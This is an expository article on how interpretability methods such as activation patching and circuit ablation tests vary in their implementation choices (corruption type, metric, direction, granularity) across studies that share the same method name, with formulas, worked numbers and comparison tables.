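# Shared method names and differing implementations in AI alignment research

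## What it means for two studies to use the same method

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. They usually describe an experiment by naming its method, such as activation patching, steering vectors, red-teaming or reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the name specifies only part of the procedure. Researchers who use activation patching, for example, must still decide what to disturb, what to compare against and what to measure. Two teams that decide differently can publish under the same method name and reach different answers.

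Activation patching is a technique for finding which part of a language model matters for a particular answer. The researcher copies some of the numbers the model computes on one text into its processing of another and checks whether the answer changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", restored the clean numbers at one place inside the model, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end in "Mary". They replaced the second "John" with "Alice" in a copy of each sentence, moved the model's internal state at that word from the copy into the original,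 and measured the change in the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John".

Meng and colleagues added noise and measured a probability, a procedure they called causal tracing. Another team swapped a name and measured a difference of scores. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) treat adding noise and swapping names as two settings of a single technique, activation patching. They found little consensus in the literature about which settings to use.

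### What the experiments act on

A prompt is the text that a researcher gives a model. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total. An activation is any such list of numbers, whether the running total at one layer and position or the output of a single head. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

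After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If $l(v)$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{l(v)}}{\sum_u e^{l(u)}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probability of "Mary" falls whenever some unrelated word gains. In the ratio of two probabilities the sum cancels, which leaves

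$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{\,l(a)-l(b)}$$

A logit difference thus compares two candidate answers and ignores all the others.

Logit difference and probability can give quite different impressions of the same model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured GPT-2 small both ways on 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind. The mean logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was 49%. Studies can also have technical reasons for choosing one measure over the other. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in a word, used the logit difference partly because it has a linear relation to the running total, which allows each component's contribution to be read as one term in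 a sum.

A hyperparameter is a setting that a person fixes before a run, unlike the model's weights, which are learned in training. For example, Meng and colleagues set the strength of the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda also use the word for the decision between noise and swapping, and the one between probability and logit difference. "Choice" is a simpler word for any decision that someone must make before a method can run. A study's specification is the full list of its choices.

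### Label, specification, estimand, result

Two studies can share a label (the name they give the method) without sharing a specification. They can also have the same or different estimands. In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a procedure is meant to estimate, as distinct from the number it returns. The studies' results can also agree or disagree.

Weighing yourself can illustrate each gap. Two colleagues both "weigh themselves every day", but one does it at home, undressed, at seven in the morning, and the other does it at the gym, in shoes, after lunch. They share little besides the label. A dieter and a heart patient, by contrast, might use the same model of scale and both step on it undressed at seven. Their procedures match, but the dieter wants to know how much fat she has lost, and the patient's doctor wants to know how much water he is retaining. A kilogram gained overnight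 is therefore a nuisance to her and a warning to the doctor. Finally, two nurses may both want to measure the patient's retained water and still record different figures, because one weighs him before breakfast and the other after it.

The gap between specification and estimand is the hardest to see, because the written methods can be identical. Dahiya and Blondin encountered it in their own study. Early in the training of Pythia 160M, a small open model, their swap of "John" for "Alice" raised the logit difference by 0.953. That number could estimate either the effect of bringing in a new name or the effect of losing the old activation, whatever replaced it. To find out which, they also replaced the activation with random numbers of the same overall magnitude, and this raised the logit difference by 0.920. They concluded that the increase came almost entirely from losing the old activation.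 The comparison was useful because the two specifications differed yet gave almost the same result.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have long had names for these confusions. In 1904, Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. Truman Kelley added the converse in 1927, the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are different because they have different names. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* recounts that Kelley's example was the pair "intelligence" and "achievement". *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives newer examples from personality questionnaires. Two scales may both be called "orderliness" when one asks people whether they do unexpected things and the other asks whether they can never find anything. "Grit" and "conscientiousness"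 are an example of the jangle fallacy.

Two 2026 papers describe different experiments under the heading "activation patching". In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, the prompt is a list of word pairs, such as hot and cold, big and small, which the model should continue with another opposite. The researchers scramble the pairs (house and cold, eagle and small), insert an attention head's average activation from intact lists, and measure the probability of the expected word. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, the researchers exchange activations between two intact contexts, in both directions, and count how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens match those of the context that supplied the activation. They also compute a ratio based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is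 from another. The two papers' scores have no common unit for comparison.

Activation patching also goes by different names. Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, add noise to the embeddings of key words, restore clean activations one at a time, and call this activation patching. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, follows much the same steps but calls them causal tracing. Both take the procedure from Meng and colleagues. They measure its effect differently, though, so even this pair is not a pure case of one method with two names. The diffusion study reports the share of the lost probability that is recovered. Cheng and colleagues subtract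 the change in one candidate's log-probability from the change in another's. The softmax sum cancels in that subtraction, so they plot a change in logit difference.

Terms for estimands also vary in meaning between papers. Meng and colleagues define the indirect effect as the probability of the right answer with one clean activation restored, minus its probability under noise alone. Their direct effect is the part of the noise's influence that bypasses that activation. Wang and colleagues use "direct effect" for an attention head's influence on the output that does not pass through any later head. Their main technique, path patching, is designed to isolate this effect. Both usages are correct. The direct effect bypasses the component under study in the first paper and starts from it in the second because Meng and colleagues treat the component as a stage between cause and outcome, whereas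 Wang and colleagues treat it as the cause.

*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examines 17 influential papers that compute social measures such as "bias" or "ideology" from text, and finds only one that clearly checked its measure against an independent instrument at the same level of analysis. Two papers that both report "bias" may therefore measure different mixtures of things. The paper calls this a textbook setting for the jangle fallacy, but assuming that two things are the same because they share a name is usually called the jingle fallacy.

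Of the two errors, the jingle is more likely to survive in a literature. *Beyond redundancy* observes that psychologists have paid more attention to jangle, and attributes this to the fact that standard statistics can show when two scales measure nearly the same thing. When two measures already share a name, nobody has a reason to run that test. There has been some progress on automatic detection. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, the researchers use a program to look for scales with similar labels but different questions, and for scales with different labels but similar questions, though the number of fallacies it finds depends on where they set the cut-off. Their approach relies on the content of a psychological measure being a list of sentences, whereas much of the content of a patching experiment is code.

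### The complaint in machine learning

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed misuse of language, in large part the overloading of technical terms, among four bad habits of their field. "Deconvolution" properly means reversing a convolution, a filtering operation, but deep-learning researchers came to use it for a different operation, common in image generators, that does not reverse a convolution. "Covariate shift" meant a change in the inputs while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays fixed. An influential paper on batch normalization, a training technique, used it for any change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and that paper was then the top Google Scholar result for the term. Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's expression for words that pack several meanings together, and gave "interpretability"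 as an example.

Their paper was written for a workshop debate. It gives selected examples, some from the two writers' own work, and doesn't count how common the habit is. The examples also differ from activation patching. "Deconvolution", for instance, had an exact definition that people strayed from, and a careful writer could go back to it. Activation patching seems to have no original definition to go back to, only a family of variants, so researchers have to state the choices they made instead.

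Another of the four habits, failing to identify where an improvement came from, is closer to the problem of shared method names. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues on a series of published gains in language modelling. The original papers credited new network designs, but the gains came from better hyperparameter tuning. When the designs were compared on equal terms, the LSTM, which has hardly been modified since 1997, beat the newer ones.

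AI researchers still use the same term for different things. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) note in *Rigor in AI* that researchers use "hallucination" for output that is nonsensical, factually wrong, or absent from the input or the training data. They make a similar point about "mechanistic interpretability", the field that studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour and that includes activation patching.

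### Why shared names look like progress

Differences between implementations matter because people are tempted to see a shared method as a sign that a young field is settling down. This idea owes much to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, a young field consists of rival schools, each starting from its own foundations. It matures when its members accept a paradigm, a concrete scientific achievement from which they take their problems, methods and standards. Alignment researchers often call their own field pre-paradigmatic, a term adapted from Kuhn's "pre-paradigm". On this view, a growing number of papers that use activation patching would seem to show that the field is maturing.

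Kuhn gives that inference only weak support. He argued that members of a mature field share, above all, a stock of worked examples that students learn to imitate, and he allowed that scientists could agree on which achievement to follow while disagreeing about the rules it contains. Activation patching may have the beginnings of such an example. Zhang and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, uses the same two. A shared example is more definite than a shared name, but it has not kept research practice uniform, as the scrambled word pairs and exchanged contexts used in 2026 show.

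Method names are easy to survey because a program can search thousands of abstracts for "activation patching" in seconds. Implementation choices are harder to collect. The diffusion-model study, for instance, reports the noise levels and the number of layers restored together in an appendix. A survey of names measures nominal agreement, meaning that studies use the same label. Implementation-level agreement means that studies make the same choices, or that their variants give the same answer on the same material. The number of studies using a label can rise without any change in implementation-level agreement.

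Better standards might not make the choices easier to find. Olteanu and colleagues cite a hypothesis from Geiger and colleagues that researchers in fields with well-established methods follow good practice more often but report it less, presumably because everyone takes it for granted. If so, when a paper doesn't state its noise level, the team may have followed a convention or never considered the matter, and readers would have to check the code to find out.

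## Activation patching

Most activation patching experiments need three runs of a model, which Zhang and Nanda illustrate with two landmarks. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should lead to "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its stored clean value. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that component carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Repeating the patched run for every attention head or layer shows which ones matter.

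### Three measures of the effect

Let $r$ be the answer to the clean prompt ("Paris") and $r'$ the answer to the corrupted prompt ("Rome"), and let the subscripts cl, * and pt stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs. Zhang and Nanda compare three definitions of the patching effect. One is the gain in the probability of the clean answer:

$$P_{pt}(r) - P_{*}(r)$$

Another takes the logit difference, $LD = l(r) - l(r')$, and divides its gain by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

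$$\frac{LD_{pt} - LD_{*}}{LD_{cl} - LD_{*}}$$

On this scale 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean result in full. The last definition uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and measures how much closer the patch brings the model's full output to that of the clean run:

$$D_{KL}(P_{cl}\,\|\,P_{*}) - D_{KL}(P_{cl}\,\|\,P_{pt}), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

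Probability and logit difference can rank the same components differently. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers. One component raises the logit difference from −5 to −3, which raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.7% to 4.7%. Another raises the logit difference from −1 to 1, which raises the probability from 27% to 73%. Both add 2 to the logit difference, but the second looks about eleven times as important when measured by probability.

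### Noise or a different landmark

In the best-known early version of the method, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject instead of replacing it with another subject. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), this noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same token. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name.

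Zhang and Nanda tested how much this result depends on the noise. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts from the same datasets, equal in length but with different answers, and used each prompt in turn as the clean one. They corrupted it either by replacing its subject with the paired prompt's subject or by adding noise as Meng and colleagues had. In the noise condition, they used the paired prompt's answer to compute a logit difference. They then restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly near layer 16. With replacement, this peak did not stand out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak.

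Meng and colleagues reported that their results were robust to different noise settings, but their check covered only one kind of corruption. Even for that kind, the range of workable noise levels may be narrower than the check suggests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that with slightly weaker noise the model can still produce the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

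Noise does not always exaggerate the peak, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that it does. When they gave addition and subtraction problems to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement produced a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions produced nearly the same peak.

### Which attention heads turn up

They also tried to recover a known circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce one behaviour. Wang and colleagues had found such a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by putting "Mary" in its place. They patched every head in turn over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability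 as the measure, the two corruptions led to different lists:

| Heads in the circuit | What they do | Detected with noise | Detected with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | copy a name to the output | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| S-inhibition heads | steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Duplicate token heads | register that a name has occurred before | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
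| Induction heads | register the repetition by another route | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative name movers | lower the score of the right name | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, so neither list contains false discoveries, but both are badly incomplete. Each list alone would give a reader a different idea of how the model does the task.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never met in training, and the same experiment gave them some evidence. Head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10, counting from zero), which reads the noisy embeddings directly, helps the model on normal sentences but appeared to harm it with noise. The name movers directed an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name on clean prompts. With noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21, whereas with replacement they kept their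 usual pattern and switched names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a single task in a small model.

Two further tasks show that the choice of implementation affects some results more than others. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Measured by logit difference, replacement identified five heads and noise identified eight, with three in common. In the other task, a four-layer model had to complete the documentation of a Python function, and heads 3.0 and 3.6 were identified under both corruptions and all three measures. Earlier researchers had identified the same two as the heads that move the answer into place.

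### What a measure can hide

The measure also affects where in a sentence the facts seem to be. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects at the last token of the subject's name by those at its middle tokens. With replacement, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference. Meng and colleagues singled out the last subject token in their proposal, but with noise and logit difference, the summed effects were larger at the middle tokens.

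Probability also has a blind spot for heads that do harm, and simple arithmetic shows why. A probability cannot be negative, so

$$P_{pt}(r) - P_{*}(r) \;\ge\; -P_{*}(r)$$

When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Across all heads, the average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the lower threshold for detection was 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Restoring a head therefore had to lower the probability from 0.03 to below 0.003 for the head to be detected. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, scored −0.022 and went undetected. When they used noise instead, the corrupted probability was 0.13, so it had further to fall, and both negative name movers were detected.

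When Zhang and Nanda used a harsher corruption, replacing all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they could not detect either negative name mover by probability. They could still detect both by logit difference, which has no lower bound.

Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite problem. Stolfo and colleagues studied arithmetic with a measure based on relative changes in probability and found a very sharp peak. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the peak and traced much of its sharpness to the measure's denominator, the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. That probability is usually tiny when the prompt is corrupted by replacement, so dividing by it magnifies any gap between layers.

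Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises whether the logit for "Paris" goes up or the logit for "Rome" goes down. A corrupted model usually favours "Rome" strongly, so a patch that damages the model and flattens its output will lower the logit for "Rome" and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately and computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run. Where the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most. Measures that record only whether the right answer ranks first are better for checking a finished circuit than for finding one, because they miss any contribution too small to change the ranking on its own.

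### How many layers, and which word

Meng and colleagues used sliding-window patching, which restores the MLPs of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer alone and adding up the effects over the same window. Like the original study, they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects by probability. The peak from joint patching was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers showed only a weak peak at layer 15.

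They offered two possible explanations: patching a window may block corrupted information that would otherwise leak in between the patched layers, or several layers may together have an effect that none has alone. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) later proved that when patches insert corrupted values into a clean run, the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair and every larger group. Five layers have 26 of these interaction terms, which a sum of single-layer results leaves out. The terms can be large, and either positive or negative. In GPT-2 small, corrupting all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference less than corrupting only the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit.

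The choice of word to corrupt mattered as much as the choice between noise and replacement. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers with every combination of corruption and measure. They then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. This time they found all three name movers with five of the six combinations and one with the sixth, replacement with probability, but they no longer detected any S-inhibition heads.

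Heimersheim and Nanda explain that such results arise because patching traces only the differences between the two prompts. If one prompt mentions Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden, an experiment can locate the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not a component that registers that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. Changing which word is corrupted therefore changes the quantity being estimated, even if the rest of the code stays the same.

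### Restoring and breaking

Zhang and Nanda copy clean activations into a corrupted run in all their experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run, noising. Both terms apply whether or not the corruption consists of noise. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

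The two tests would be interchangeable if each component worked alone. Suppose instead that component C produces the right answer by combining A and B:

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | still wrong, because B remains corrupted | breaks |
| C needs either A or B | recovers | still right, because B remains clean |

A researcher who only denoises will miss A and B in the circuit that needs both, and one who only noises will miss them in the circuit that needs either. An unchanged output is therefore easy to misread. *PatchLens* tells non-experts that it means the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, which is wrong if A needs B. A positive result can also mislead. Nanda notes in *How to think about activation patching* that when many heads carry the same information, patching any one of them can give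 a good score even though none is necessary.

Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that combines the two words. If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already includes the results of all earlier computation. Restoring only the head has no effect, so denoising misses it, while noising reveals both components.

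Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned this asymmetry into a theorem. Let $Y_{cl}$ and $Y_*$ be the measured output of the clean and corrupted runs, $Y_{dn}$ the output after denoising one component and $Y_{no}$ the output after noising it. The denoising effect is $Y_{dn} - Y_*$ and the noising effect is $Y_{cl} - Y_{no}$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$Y_{cl} - Y_{no} - Y_{dn} + Y_{*}$$

This difference is the interaction, the extent to which a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the interaction for A is +1 in the circuit that needs both and −1 in the circuit that needs either. The paper's contribution is to show that denoising and noising estimate different quantities in the theory of causal mediation, since the subtraction itself is elementary.

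How much the difference matters depends on the prompts. The researchers ranked the attention heads of several models by each effect and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. They also proved a bound under which the interaction shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations approach each other. A team can therefore nearly ignore the direction only if its two prompts are very similar. Because the choices in a patching specification aren't independent, it is risky to vary one at a time and conclude that the rest don't matter.

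Neither noising nor denoising gives the better ranking in every case. The Mary-and-John circuit contains backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. Noising gives the backup heads low scores because the name movers are still working. Denoising gives the duplicate token heads scores near zero because they matter only when other heads are active at the same time.

A theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares patching with ablation, which removes a component's contribution instead of importing one from a run on another input. The theorem applies to an idealised model that sums its components' contributions and decides by the sign of the total. Patching a component changes the total by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, whereas ablating it subtracts its contribution on the receiving input.

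In one of his constructions, two components each contribute −0.5 on one input, for a total of −1, and +1 on another, for a total of 2. Patching either component from the positive input into the negative one gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating either one leaves −0.5, which doesn't. Each component therefore seems decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. The formulas also allow the reverse. A component that contributes −5 on both inputs shows no effect under patching, though ablating it could flip the decision. Real models are not simple sums, and much of Khemais's paper is about the error this causes. Still, a disagreement between patching and ablation doesn't by itself show that either experiment went wrong.

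### Recommendations and their limits

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words, and using noise only when no suitable replacement of equal length exists. They prefer logit difference as the metric, consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, and advise against probability. They suggest patching single layers first and patching windows of layers only if the single-layer effects are small. They interpret the result of window patching as a joint effect of the whole window. They also suggest corrupting different words in turn.

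Their evidence comes only from denoising, in left-to-right language models of up to 6 billion parameters. The restriction to denoising is more serious, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance. At least one of the arguments depends on denoising. It hid head 11.10 because a harmful head has to lower the probability of the right name, which is already near zero. Noising starts from the clean run, where that probability averaged 0.48, and corrupting a harmful head would raise it, so the floor would not hide the head's effect.

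Because the logit difference is linear, researchers can calculate each component's share of it, but that share is not the same as the effect of changing the component. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether such shares predict the effects of patching in two reward models, which score a text with a single number instead of predicting the next word. The shares did not predict the effects, with average rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027.

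### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Nanda presented their paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024. A handful of later papers show how much practices still vary, but they are too few to establish how common each one has become.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a 2026 study of letter counting, follows the recommendations closely. The researchers changed the word or the letter in prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is", denoised one component at a time, and reported the normalised logit difference. They rejected probability as a patching metric because it reacts too strongly to small logit changes in some ranges and hardly at all in others. The recommendations leave other choices open, so another team could follow all of them and still publish noticeably different numbers. In this study, the researchers compared the right count with the average of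 the two strongest wrong answers, and kept only pairs of prompts whose logit differences were more than 0.5 apart. They also gave larger effects more weight when averaging scores, so that 0.1 and 0.5 average to 0.43 instead of 0.3.

Other measures remain in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) also relies on the logit difference, whereas *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports changes in probability. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from garbled prompts, tracks only the logit of the target word. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that this tends to work in practice, but caution that it can pick up components that raise the logits of many words at once. Technical constraints narrowed the results of *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. Deleting or inserting words changes a prompt's length, so positions no longer line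 up, and the researchers could patch only prompts with replaced or misspelt words. To save computation, they patched only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one.

*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applies patching to models that read images. The clean run uses the original picture, and the corrupted run uses a blurred or otherwise degraded version. The paper normalises each recovery by dividing it by the gap between the two runs. This makes different models comparable but gives noisy results where the gap is small, as it is for changes in brightness. Patching also serves a different purpose here than in Zhang and Nanda's work. The paper treats the clean activation as the best possible repair for one part of the model, so the score is an upper limit on what any repair of that part could achieve.

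Some studies use no corrupted prompt. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) runs two models on the same prompt and copies neuron activations from one into the other, repeating this for each new word of a long answer. The aim is to find neurons linked to contamination, meaning test questions that leaked into the training data. *Weight Patching* (2026) also describes copying activations from a specialised model into its base model on a fixed input, and distinguishes this from the standard procedure. The term "activation patching" covers this two-model method as well as the landmark experiment, although the method traces a difference between models instead of between prompts.

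The distinction between activation patching and ablation is also unclear. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, treat activation patching as another name for the usual way of ablating a component and note that the details vary greatly. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patching from setting activations to zero, but accept that zeroing can be seen as a kind of patching. In Nadaf's software, noising, denoising and zeroing are three modes of a single patching tool. Each mode answers a different question, so readers need to know which mode someone used, not only that they used the tool.

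Alternative names for activation patching add to the confusion. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* repeats three of the four synonyms that Zhang and Nanda list, and Heimersheim and Nanda add resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for the noise procedure of Meng and colleagues and others use it for denoising in general. They classify resample ablation as noising in their table of techniques, so two papers that treat these names as synonyms may describe patching in opposite directions.

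Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, observe that researchers often leave such choices implicit. Some now document them in detail. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches "filler" tokens and defines filler for each model. For a Gemma model, filler means line breaks and indentation in the response. For a DeepSeek model, it also includes punctuation and the final line break of the prompt. The paper reports 95% confidence intervals, obtained by resampling the prompts 1,000 times. These intervals show how much the results might change with other prompts, but not how much they would change if both models had the same definition of filler.

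## Ablation tests of circuits and features

Activation patching usually identifies components one at a time. A researcher who thinks several of them form a circuit still has to check that together they are enough to produce the behaviour. The usual test is to ablate everything else. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces activations outside the circuit with values that carry no information about the answer, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains.

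Wang and colleagues tested their Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small like this. Let $LD_M(x)$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$, and $LD_C(x)$ the logit difference when only the circuit is intact. Their faithfulness score is

$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[LD_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[LD_M(x)]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts. The circuit scored 87%. A score of 100% would mean that it favours the right name as strongly as the full model does, on average. Below 0% it would favour the wrong name, and above 100% it would favour the right name more strongly than the model whose behaviour it should explain.

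*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much of a faithfulness score like 87% comes from the circuit and how much from the test.

### Six choices

They list six choices a researcher has to make before running such a test. The first is granularity, the size of the pieces the researcher divides the model into, such as whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons.

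The researcher next chooses which type of component to cut. In node ablation, the researcher replaces a head's output, and every later part of the model receives the replacement. In edge ablation, only one chosen later component receives it, and the rest still get the original output. Researchers can also cut a whole path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

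The researcher also has to choose a replacement value. The simplest is zero, but zero has no special meaning for most activations, so zeroing a component can push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Replacing the activation with noise has the same drawback. Resample ablation inserts the component's activation from another prompt, and mean ablation inserts its average over a set of prompts. Both preserve information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

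Token positions matter because some researchers include them in the definition of a circuit. A head might then belong to the circuit only at the second "John", for example. Researchers can ablate that head at all other positions, or ignore positions and treat the head as a single unit.

The last two choices are the direction (corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one) and the set (the circuit or everything outside it). Together they determine what counts as success:

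| | Acting on the circuit | Acting on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a clean run | the behaviour should disappear | the behaviour should survive |
| Restore a corrupted run | the behaviour should return | the behaviour should stay absent |

A good circuit should match the full model both when the researcher corrupts everything else in a clean run and when the researcher restores only the circuit in a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues point out that in the second test, clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections outside it. The first test closes that route by corrupting all the outside connections.

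They then classified seven earlier works: those of Meng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, a study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues (2020), the automated circuit search ACDC by Conmy and colleagues (2023), the greater-than study by Hanna and colleagues (2023), the Python documentation study by Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), and a study by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

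| Work | Granularity | Component | Value inserted | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | heads, neurons | node | clean activation | all | restore | circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | layers | node | clean activation | specific | restore | circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | heads | node (path in the search) | mean | specific | corrupt | everything else |
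| Conmy and colleagues | heads, MLPs | edge | corrupted activation | all | corrupt | everything else |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | heads | node | clean activation | all (specific in the search) | restore | circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | heads, MLPs | path | corrupted activation | all | corrupt | everything else |
| Nanda and colleagues | heads, MLPs | path | corrupted activation | specific | corrupt | everything else |

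No two rows match on all six choices, but the greater-than and sports studies differ only in whether they distinguish token positions.

This table omits Meng and colleagues' noise because it lists only the values inserted, which in their case were clean activations. It also omits the metric, which Miller and colleagues treat as a further choice on top of the six. They describe Heimersheim and Janiak's documentation study as restoring the circuit in their table, but as ablating everything outside it in their appendix. Recovering a specification from a published paper is evidently hard even for people who set out to do it.

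### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. They replaced the ablated activations with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names, using about seven prompts for each sentence template. Miller and colleagues repeated the test by ablating either nodes or edges, using either mean or resampled activations, with or without distinguishing between token positions. They computed their averages over 100 prompts.

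Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ignoring token positions consistently lowered the score. Across these variants, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The variant closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with edges and specific positions, had a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that if the original team had seen such scores, they would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have included different edges.

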